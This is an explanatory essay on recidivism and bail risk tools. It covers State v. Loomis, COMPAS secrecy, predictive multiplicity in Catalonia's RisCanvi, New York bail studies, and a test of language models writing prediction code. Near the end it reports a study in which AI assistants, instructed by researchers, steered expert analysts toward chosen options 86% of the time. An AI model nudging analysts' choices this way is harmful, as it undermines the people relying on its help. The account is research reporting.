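A language model could also do worse than the theorem requires. The proofs rule out meeting every condition at once, but a given predictor may not meet any of them. The designers of a conventional tool fit it to past outcomes, which tends to bring its scores into line with observed rates, at least in the place where the data came from. A general-purpose model hasn't been fitted this way to Broward County or anywhere else, so its scores could be miscalibrated for both groups, by different amounts, and its error rates could be unequal too.

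## Challenging one person's score: State v. Loomis and Catalonia's RisCanvi

The Broward County dispute was about how COMPAS treats groups. A defendant who thinks his own score is wrong has a different problem, because he has to find the mistake in a calculation he can't see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered such a challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It let judges keep using COMPAS at sentencing, but only with a written list of warnings about its limits.

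### The sentence and the appeal

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, alleged that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting in February 2013, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any role in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still weigh them at sentencing.

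Judge Scott Horne ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS printout whose three bars showed that Loomis had a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a caution from the state's Department of Corrections that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

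Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences came to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge who reads the bars does not know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even which state those people come from. Horne refused the request. He said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own view and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

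### Secrecy, individual treatment and gender

On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the score's accuracy. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Wisconsin courts let them review the background report for mistakes. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), US Supreme Court justices had found that a judge violated due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on information the defence had never seen. Loomis compared the score's secret formula to that information.

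The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same printout. The printout listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Loomis could correct any wrong answer and use other facts to argue that the score was too high.

Loomis's second argument was that COMPAS had led the judge to sentence him as a member of a group. Thompson compared the tool to car insurance, which is priced using the accident records of similar drivers. The Department of Corrections explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that there would be a due process problem if the score determined the sentence, but they held that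 as one factor among several it gives the judge more information about the individual.

Loomis's third argument was about gender. Because the COMPAS formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it uses a defendant's sex, and the justices did not settle the question. Loomis believed that the formula treats being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers believed that it scores men and women alike and then compares each person with others of the same sex. The court held that using sex makes the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. The Broward County results support the point about accuracy, since the same "high" label there overstated women's risk. But Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether an accurate generalisation about men can justify treating one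 man differently.

### What the court allowed

The justices ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether probation officers can safely supervise someone in the community, and when setting the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

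Every background report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the formula weighs each factor;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
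- its developers built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

All the justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also disclosed how little the court itself understood about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and got few answers, and then refused a brief that Northpointe had offered to file. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The company summarised the outcome more simply in the subtitle of equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

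### Whether the warnings help

Loomis's case gives some reason for doubt. Horne had the department's caution in front of him, and he still cited the score while ruling out probation. The justices accepted his later statement that the score had made no difference. That may well be true, since Loomis had 12 arrests and had repeatedly failed under supervision. But a judge could sincerely say the same even if the score had swayed him, and an appeal court has no way to tell whether it had. Nor can it tell whether a judge only considered a score or relied on it, which is the distinction Roggensack drew.

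The permitted and forbidden uses also overlap. A judge may use the score to assess whether a defendant can be safely supervised in the community but not to decide whether to send him to prison, and these are nearly the same decision when the options are prison or probation.

A larger difficulty is that the warnings contain no numbers. Suppose a judge is sentencing a Black defendant with a score of 8 and reads that COMPAS may rate minority offenders too high. She cannot tell whether to treat the 8 as a 7, a 5 or an 8. In Broward County, Black and white defendants rated "high" had similar rearrest rates, so lowering the Black defendants' scores would have made estimates of their risk less accurate. The warning about Wisconsin's population is just as hard to apply, because the state's true rates could be higher or lower than the national ones. A local validation study would replace that warning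 with figures, and the justices said courts should update the warnings as evidence comes in.

The justices in Loomis cited two studies of COMPAS but said that they were in no position to evaluate the research. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department concluded that the tool was reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

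Not knowing the formula also makes it hard for a judge to adjust the score for new information. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker of Duke University take up law professor Brandon Garrett's remark that the judge understands the score no better than the defence does. They argue that a judge who does not know how much a defendant's age or record added to the score cannot work out how much a new drug treatment programme should take off, and so must either ignore the score or largely accept it. With the Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, a judge can see that a pending charge added 3 points to the new-arrest score, and can subtract them if the prosecutor has since dropped the charge.

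For the defendant, the warnings supply some general objections to COMPAS. They don't help him show that his own score is wrong.

### Errors that nobody outside can trace

The Wisconsin justices assumed that a defendant can protect himself if he can check the answers on the form. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a case where checking was not enough. Glenn Rodríguez was up for parole when someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. The board denied him parole, and he noticed the mistake only afterwards. He could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the wrong answer had affected his score.

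Rudin and her colleagues argue that such mistakes must be common on a long form. If clerks got, for illustration, 1% of answers wrong, a form with ten questions would contain an error about 10% of the time and one with 137 questions about 75% of the time. The 75% figure overstates the chance of an error affecting a risk score, since most of the 137 questions are about a person's needs, as equivant has pointed out. The violence score uses at most 26 of them, but that would still leave up to a 23% chance of an error in the answers it uses.

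When a scoring formula is public, anyone can correct a mistaken entry, add up the points again and see whether the result changes. Publication does not prevent the mistakes. In San Francisco, someone entered too short a criminal history into a simple, open scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release.

The Duke team also looked for errors in the Broward County data. They found people with long records and the lowest possible score for violence. One man had 28 prior charges, and his charges included eleven for robbery with a deadly weapon. The team concluded that such a score should be impossible unless someone had entered the record wrongly or left it out. This goes further than the evidence allows. The team had no access to the formula and had counted charges, but the company answered that COMPAS counts arrests, and a single arrest can lead to many charges. When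 the researchers redid part of their analysis with arrests, the general score tracked criminal history somewhat more clearly.

### The formula in the practitioners' guide

Their best evidence concerns age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners prints a formula for the violence score:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

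The guide does not give the weights (each w), but in its equation every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. To test this, the researchers looked at the lowest raw score at each age. Most people with these scores had no earlier record, so they should have differed in little except age. If the guide's equation was right, their scores should have formed a straight line when plotted against age.

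The scores fell with age along a bent line, not a straight one. Each extra year took 0.205 off the raw violence score up to the age of about 22, but only 0.025 after 48. The general score's decline also slowed with age. The test relies on the assumption that some people of nearly every age had the lowest-risk answers about work and education, because the researchers had no data on those answers.

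If they are right, exactly how COMPAS scores change with age matters to anyone studying the tool from outside. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants were more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, sex and record. But Black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33. If a statistical model gets the effect of age slightly wrong, some of that effect can look like an effect of race. The 2018 paper states that ProPublica treated age as a straight line, although the journalists had compared broad age groups. The published version, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, is more careful on this point and concludes that any link between race and the scores may be explained entirely by defendants' ages and criminal records.

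That conclusion is itself uncertain. After removing the estimated effect of age, the researchers tried to predict the rest of each score with and without knowing the defendant's race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 in one model of the general score. Such a small improvement does not rule out a modest difference between the groups, and only the company can check whether one exists. The result also does not change the false positive rates that ProPublica counted, which require no assumption about the formula.

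Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. In the passages that Rudin and colleagues quote, they call the printed formula "clearly informal" and explain that the guide leaves out how the company transforms the variables because it is not a technical document. Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" By saying that the variables are transformed, Jackson and Mendoza come close to conceding the researchers' point about age, because a transformed variable need not have a straight-line effect.

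Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. That access does not extend to the defendant. If Wisconsin's agencies had it, it had done little good, since the state's own lawyer could not explain the tool to the justices.

The company's reason for secrecy is commercial. Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* quotes a company executive who called the algorithms "a core piece" of the business. Rudin and her colleagues accept that a company that spent years on a product has a claim to protect it, but they see no need for the product, because short public rules predict about as well. One such rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The researchers don't recommend this rule, but a 30-year-old with four priors could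 see at once from it that he should check whether all four are his.

Courts can also allow limited access to a formula without making it public. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools*, cite *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal case in New York in which Rudin examined COMPAS as an expert witness under strict confidentiality terms. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues that trade secret privilege developed in civil lawsuits and should not apply in criminal cases, where a judge can order limited disclosure and forbid the defence to pass it on. Such disclosure would have helped Rodríguez if he could have found and paid an expert.

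### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with full disclosure, a defendant could still ask why the developers chose this formula over another that works just as well. Predictive multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. In an invented example, a prison service has records on 100 people and is choosing between two simple rules. Rule A labels everyone under 25 high risk, and Rule B labels everyone with three or more convictions high risk.

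| Group | People | Reoffended | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, three or more convictions | 20 | 14 | High | High |
| Under 25, fewer convictions | 20 | 9 | High | Low |
| 25 or older, three or more convictions | 20 | 9 | Low | High |
| 25 or older, fewer convictions | 40 | 8 | Low | Low |

Each rule labels 40 people high risk, and 23 of them reoffend. Each also wrongly labels 17 people high risk and 17 reoffenders low risk, so both are 66% accurate, with identical false positive and false negative rates. The service could not use a validation study based on these measures to choose between them. Yet the rules classify 40 of the 100 people differently. A 22-year-old with one conviction is high risk under Rule A and low risk under Rule B only because the rules differ.

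*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how often this happens with real prisoners. It studies RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. The tool combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a low, medium or high rating. Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which he began offending, and 23 can change, such as his education. Prison staff use the rating when they advise on a prisoner's parole, the strictness of his regime and his rehabilitation programme.

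RisCanvi predicts whether a person will return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. This measure excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it is laborious to record because some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a computer program, which matched the department's labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. The program gave them labels for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. In 39% of cases, the person returned to prison.

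They built their set of models in two steps:

1. They had a computer search for the most accurate points scale with whole-number weights, in which progress such as further education could never raise a prisoner's score. They ran the search ten times from different random starting points, for four hours each time, and got ten scales.
2. Starting from each of the ten, they searched for scales that made at most one percentage point more errors on the training data but had smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept the best of these.

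This produced 78 scales, any of which the prison service could reasonably have adopted. Singh and Castillo applied all of them to the 1,881 people released in 2019. Nearly 70% of these people got the same prediction from every scale. The other 560 or so got at least one "will reoffend" and at least one "will not".

Singh and Castillo regard this result as reassuring, and by one measure it is. Two scales picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, although their weights differed widely. Agreement could have been much lower. If 78 models were each wrong about a third of the time and their errors were spread as evenly as possible across people, 26 models would be wrong and 52 right about each person. Then 26 × 52 = 1,352 of the 3,003 pairs of models would disagree about each person, and the average agreement would be only 55%. In Catalonia the scales mostly made the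 same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

But the 91% is an average over pairs of models, and a prisoner's result comes from only one. The relevant figure for him is the 30%, which is a minimum because adding more equally accurate scales to the set could only increase the number of people with conflicting predictions. Singh and Castillo note that they did not test whether some further scale could reverse any given person's result.

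### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose that the prison service run all the models and give each prisoner the lowest score any of them produces, so that he counts as high risk only if every model rates him high risk. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle that courts resolve doubt in the defendant's favour, and describe it as a built-in appeal. A prisoner who found an equally good model that gave him a better result would win his objection, so under their proposal he gets that result without having to search for the model.

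In the invented example, this policy would label only the 20 people in the first row high risk. The number wrongly flagged falls from 17 to 6, while the number missed rises from 17 to 26. Accuracy rises slightly, from 66% to 68%, because fewer than half of the people the rules disagree about go on to reoffend. Much the same happened with the people released in 2019:

| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
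|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 72% | 5% | 84% |
| A single new scale (average of the first ten) | 65% | 43% | 17% |
| Lowest score from 78 scales | 71% | 28% | 31% |

Compared with a single new scale, the policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 75 more who returned to prison.

Part of the benefit comes from how Singh and Castillo assembled their training data. For 2015 to 2018, they included people who had already returned to prison but left out everyone else, because the five years had not yet passed. About 55% of the people in the training data were therefore recidivists, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. Scales fitted to such data tend to predict too much reoffending, and any policy that lowers scores will correct some of the excess. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this but say that a prison service would always lack complete records for recent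 releases. They also found that training only on the complete years was less accurate.

Giving each prisoner the lowest score from 78 scales is lenient only compared with the other new models. RisCanvi now misses 84% of the people who return to prison, but it wrongly flags just 5% of those who don't. Using the lowest score instead would raise the share wrongly flagged to 28%, which would leave many more prisoners with a bad score to contest even though they would not have reoffended.

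Under this policy, adding a model to the set can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so the results also depend on how many models the researchers look for and how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

### What multiplicity adds to Loomis's complaint

Loomis argued that he could not verify his score. The court replied that he could check the answers and offer other evidence, and that the judge would know the score described a group. A prisoner in Catalonia could have all of these protections, along with a public formula and a good validation study, and still have a rating that an equally accurate formula would reverse. His file would contain no error for him to find. The Wisconsin warnings do not cover this situation because they concern whether COMPAS is accurate and for whom.

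Loomis himself may not have been such a case. Models disagree mostly about people near the threshold, and a man with 12 arrests and high scores on all three scales was probably some way above it. The problem is more serious for someone whose score is just inside the high range, but neither he nor the judge can tell how close he is to a different result unless somebody builds the alternative models and runs his file through them. A court could ask how many equally good models rate a defendant low risk. If the answer were 40 of 78, the judge would have a much clearer reason to discount a high score than any of the warnings gives her.

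### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes recidivism risk assessment as a high-risk use of AI. Singh and Castillo explain that such a system must show appropriate accuracy, robustness and resilience to inconsistencies. It must also guard against feedback loops, a requirement they see as a reason not to train on arrests. The EU's data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and RisCanvi complies by leaving the decision to humans.

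Human control of this kind can be weaker in practice than on paper. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that Catalan prison staff lowered some high RisCanvi scores and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original scores when arguing against parole. The prosecutor in La Crosse had similarly used COMPAS for a purpose that the attached caution ruled out.

The Act also requires periodic evaluation of high-risk systems, which may lead a prison service to retrain its model on newer data. Retraining can correct an outdated tool, but it also exposes a single prisoner to multiplicity, because the service may assess him with different models from one year to the next. If the new model gives less weight to education, his score could fail to improve even after he has spent the year earning a qualification.

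## New York City bail data: would an algorithm decide better than judges?

Defendants have a fair complaint if their freedom depends on which judge is on duty, just as prisoners do if their scores depend on an arbitrary choice of formula. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of algorithms with judges. It used New York City bail decisions to estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Its coauthors Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had also helped prove the theorem about fair risk scores.

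The researchers used "crime" mainly to mean missed court dates. Both figures also depend on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, which nobody could observe.

### The simulation

Bail suits this kind of comparison because New York's judges are supposed to base their decisions mainly on one question, whether the defendant will come back to court. A sentencing judge may also weigh punishment and deterrence, so a long sentence doesn't show what she expects the offender to do next. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe predicting whether defendants will return to court as very hard even for experienced judges.

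Kleinberg's team trained a machine-learning model on the same kind of facts that older tools use, such as charges and criminal history. They used gradient-boosted trees, a method based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same estimate. The computer builds many trees in sequence, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their estimates.

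The researchers then simulated a court that jailed the defendants the model rated riskiest first and worked down the list. If the court jailed as many people as the real judges had, crime fell by up to 24.7%. If it stopped as soon as crime was down to the judges' level, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people.

These gains are large for a model working from ordinary court records, and they come mostly from judges' mistakes in ranking people by risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from every level of predicted risk. The current charge seems to have misled judges. They tended to release high-risk people whose latest arrest was for something minor, and to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious.

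Kleinberg's team trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and its choices reduced crime more than the judges' own. The model had no information about a defendant's manner in court or anything else missing from the records. It weighed the recorded facts as the judges usually did, but consistently, so its advantage suggests that the judges did more harm than good when they departed from their usual practice.

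The simulated court could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. Critics of COMPAS wanted equal error rates, which is a stronger requirement, because a court can jail fewer Black defendants and still make more false positive errors about them than about white defendants.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The simulation runs into the selective labels problem, because the algorithm would release many people whom judges had kept in jail. One simple remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. The assumption fails if judges jailed them for good reasons that are missing from the records.

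In a hypothetical court, a judge hears 300 cases. The database records only how many court dates each defendant has missed. Two hundred defendants have missed one and 100 have missed two. Half of those who have missed one have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back. The judge can see these relatives, but the clerk does not record their presence.

| Group | People | Judge's decision | Would miss court if released | Estimate from the database |
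|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed date, relative present | 100 | Release | 10 | 10 |
| One missed date, no relative | 100 | Jail | 50 | 10 |
| Two missed dates | 100 | Release | 40 | 40 |

Under the judge's decisions, 50 people miss court. In the database, 10% of released people with one earlier missed date miss court, so a model fitted to the data predicts 10% for everyone with one missed date, including the 100 the judge jailed. The algorithm therefore releases all 200 people with one missed date and jails the 100 with two. A researcher who trusted the estimates would expect 20 people to miss court, 60% fewer than under the judge, with the same number in jail. In fact, 60 people would miss court, 10 more than under the judge.

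Suppose instead that the judge had jailed half of the people with one missed date because she disliked their manner, which has nothing to do with whether they return to court. The two halves would then be equally risky, and 30% of each would miss court if released. The database estimate would be right, and the algorithm would do better than the judge, with 60 people missing court instead of 70. The New York result therefore depends on whether the unrecorded facts that sway judges help predict who will miss court or are mostly noise.

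The same gap affects any tool built only on data from released defendants, such as the Public Safety Assessment. It also affects validation studies, because an AUC measured on released people may not hold for people judges jailed.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg's team could fill in part of the missing data because New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore get similar mixes of defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the records show how those people behaved.

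Suppose a second judge in the invented court hears 300 cases with the same mix and releases everyone. One hundred people miss court, including 30% of those with one earlier missed date and 40% of those with two. If the algorithm must jail 100 of her defendants, it picks those with two missed dates. That leaves 200 people free, of whom 60 miss court. The first judge also released 200 people, but only 50 of them missed court, so the comparison correctly favours the first judge. It requires no guess about anyone's behaviour, because the algorithm only jails people whom the second judge released, and the court already knows whether they appeared.

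Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants. For these defendants, Kleinberg's team ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the unrecorded facts had mattered. The results therefore depend partly on assumptions, though better ones than the simple remedy requires.

The method also assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at choosing whom to jail and differ only in how many people they jail. If lenient judges choose better, using facts the database omits, the algorithm starts with a group they have already screened, and their skill is counted as the algorithm's. Random assignment gives the judges similar defendants, but it does not rule out differences in the judges' skill.

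The simulation also assumes that judges consider only risk. If a judge knowingly released a risky defendant who would lose his job in jail, the simulation would count that as a bad prediction. Kleinberg's team checked whether concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain the algorithm's advantage over judges, and found that the advantage remained.

Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and reached narrower conclusions than the 2018 estimates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimated at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm where such mistakes occur gave better results than leaving the decisions to judges alone. The case for replacing judges in every decision was less clear, because it depended on how much weight a policymaker gives to jailing someone compared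 with a missed court date.

### Judges who override the score

Courts that adopt a tool usually let judges depart from it, so a defendant is unlikely to face a court like the simulated one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined such overrides by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk tool since the mid-2000s. The tool gives each defendant scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for new arrest, and recommends jail for anyone with a 6 for new arrest. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode it 18% of the time. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

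A judge might override a tool only because she is more lenient than the people who set its threshold. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

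Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers also had to deal with selective labels, and they also relied on the near-random assignment of cases. Suppose judges who release 80% of people with low scores see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 16% for everyone with a low score. The extension is short because many judges in the city released nearly all of these people. Unlike many methods of comparing judges, this one doesn't assume that judges are equally skilled.

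Without that step, anywhere from none to all of the jailed defendants might have offended or missed court if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, with the same number of people released.

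The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed from the others in how they used information that the tool ignores. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and not enough to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted, which predict more. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants with no detectable improvement in results.

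In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six, so a court could not use the estimates to decide who may override the score. The researchers also had to assume that judges were pursuing the law's aim of preventing missed court dates and new arrests. They found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so a judge's special concern with one of these outcomes is unlikely to explain the findings.

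### New York's own assessment

New York City began using a new release assessment in late 2019. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, a 2020 news article, puts its cost at $2.7 million. The assessment is a simple points scale, unlike the model in the simulation. Two research teams analysed more than 1.6 million arrests to build it, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency. The agency interviews people in the holding cells and gives the result to the judge and both sides' lawyers. The scoring is public, and defendants can challenge and correct their own assessments.

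The scale runs from 0 to 25, and higher scores mean a person is more likely to attend every court date. Depending on the score and the charge, the agency recommends release on recognizance (with no bail or supervision), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. A later validation study found an AUC of 0.796, higher than the AUCs in the reviews of pretrial tools. Ninety-six percent of people with the top score attended every date, compared with fewer than half of those who scored 11 or less.

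Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared the recommendations with what judges did in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023:

| Most serious charge | Recommended for release | Judge followed a recommendation to release | Judge followed a recommendation against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
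| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges were much more likely to follow the assessment when it favoured restrictions. When the agency recommended release for someone charged with a nonviolent felony, judges in the Bronx granted it 72% of the time and judges in Manhattan about 40%.

The pattern resembles the one in Kleinberg's data, where judges gave too much weight to the current charge. New Yorkers charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court, even after allowing for other differences. Judges followed the recommendation to release in only 11% of violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons, although people facing felony weapons charges also return to court more often than average. These judges may have been thinking about public safety, which New York law does not accept as a reason to set bail. The law is not entirely clear,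 though, because it also requires judges to consider factors including any history of using or possessing firearms.

The agency recommended release for nearly equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants, but in violent felony cases judges followed those recommendations for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Differences in criminal history, housing and other recorded factors accounted for about half of the 17-point gap between Black and white defendants. The assessment already takes criminal history and housing into account, so judges who also held them against defendants were counting them twice.

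Goh and colleagues conclude that judges are restricting many people who would have returned to court anyway. They point out that 92% of people charged with a violent felony and recommended for release attended every court date. This makes their conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. The figure covers only people who got out before trial. When the agency recommended release in violent felony cases, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time, and they imposed supervision in most of the other cases where they rejected the recommendation. Some of the people given bail or detention stayed in jail, and nobody knows whether they would have returned. People under supervision may have attended partly because they were supervised.

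The data also don't show whether judges read the assessment. At least one did, since the news article quotes Judge Hilary Gingold saying "He does have a perfect score" before releasing a man without bail. Other judges' decisions may have matched or differed from the assessment by coincidence. Randomised trials with real judges, such as those in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah, give better evidence of a score's effects.

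### Language models writing the prediction code

Supervision that improves attendance is an example of decision dependency, a wider problem in which past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. Anyone who builds a risk tool has to notice it, and analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether the models would account for this problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten example rows, and asked for code to predict an outcome.

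In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate, so they need to know which children will be at risk if nobody steps in. The outcome in the data is whether a new report came within six months, but only some of the families had received an investigation and services. If the services worked, children who had been in serious danger can look safe in the records. A model trained on all the records could then give a low score to the next child in the same danger, and the hotline would screen out a family that services could have helped.

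The healthcare task was to predict patients' costs without a special care programme, and the employment task was to predict earnings without job training. Zhang and Coston accepted three solutions. The simplest was to train only on people who had not received the service. The others were to include the past decision as a factor and set it to "no service" when predicting, or to reweight the untreated people to represent everyone. The share of responses with code that used an accepted solution was:

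| Models and guidance | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six earlier models, situation explained | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Six earlier models, full method given | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, situation explained | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Five newer models, full method given | 100% | 100% | 100% |

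Zhang and Coston tested the newer models in September 2026. These models needed only a plain explanation of how the service affects outcomes and when officials would use the prediction. Without that explanation, results varied widely even among the best models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses and its Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, though both succeeded every time with the employment data. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better there because the dataset is famous in research on this problem.

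Without guidance, the newer models described the problem but left it in the code in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. In child welfare, 63 of these 86 responses warned that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention, but only 25 of the 60 in healthcare did. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

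Zhang and Coston scored the code without running it, so the rates do not measure how far off the predictions would have been. Fewer than 1% of the records in the healthcare data involve someone in the care programme, so the mistake probably matters less for most patients there than for children in the hotline data.

Zhang and Coston did not test the models on criminal justice. The models might do better with bail records, since researchers have written a great deal about selective labels in bail data. But the solutions that Zhang and Coston accepted would not be enough in the invented court. Code that treated the 100 jailed people with one earlier missed date as having come to court would estimate a 5% risk for everyone with that record. Training only on released people, which is equivalent to the simplest solution they accepted, would give 10%. Both estimates are below the true figure of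 30% because the judge had used a fact that the database lacks.

The accepted solutions work only if people with the same recorded facts would have had the same average risk, whatever the official decided. When prompted to train only on untreated people, the newer models mentioned any assumption behind the method in just 21% of their responses, and the earlier models in 2%.

An expert reviewing a model's work may not add what the model left out. In a randomised study cited by Zhang and Coston, Herdağdelen and colleagues instructed AI assistants to favour randomly chosen options on questions such as which outcome to measure and which people to include. The expert analysts using the assistants chose the favoured options 86% of the time.

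## Kentucky and Virginia: what changed when whole states adopted risk scores

Kleinberg's team estimated what New York could gain by letting an algorithm decide who goes to jail. Kentucky and Virginia took a less drastic and more common approach, giving judges across each state a risk score but leaving the decisions to them. Judges in both states changed some decisions, but much less than the policies called for.

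### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976. In 2011, a pretrial officer would interview each defendant at the jail, work out a score and phone a judge within 24 hours. The judge would set bail in a few minutes, usually requiring money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a later case from Fayette County. Police arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, and a judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

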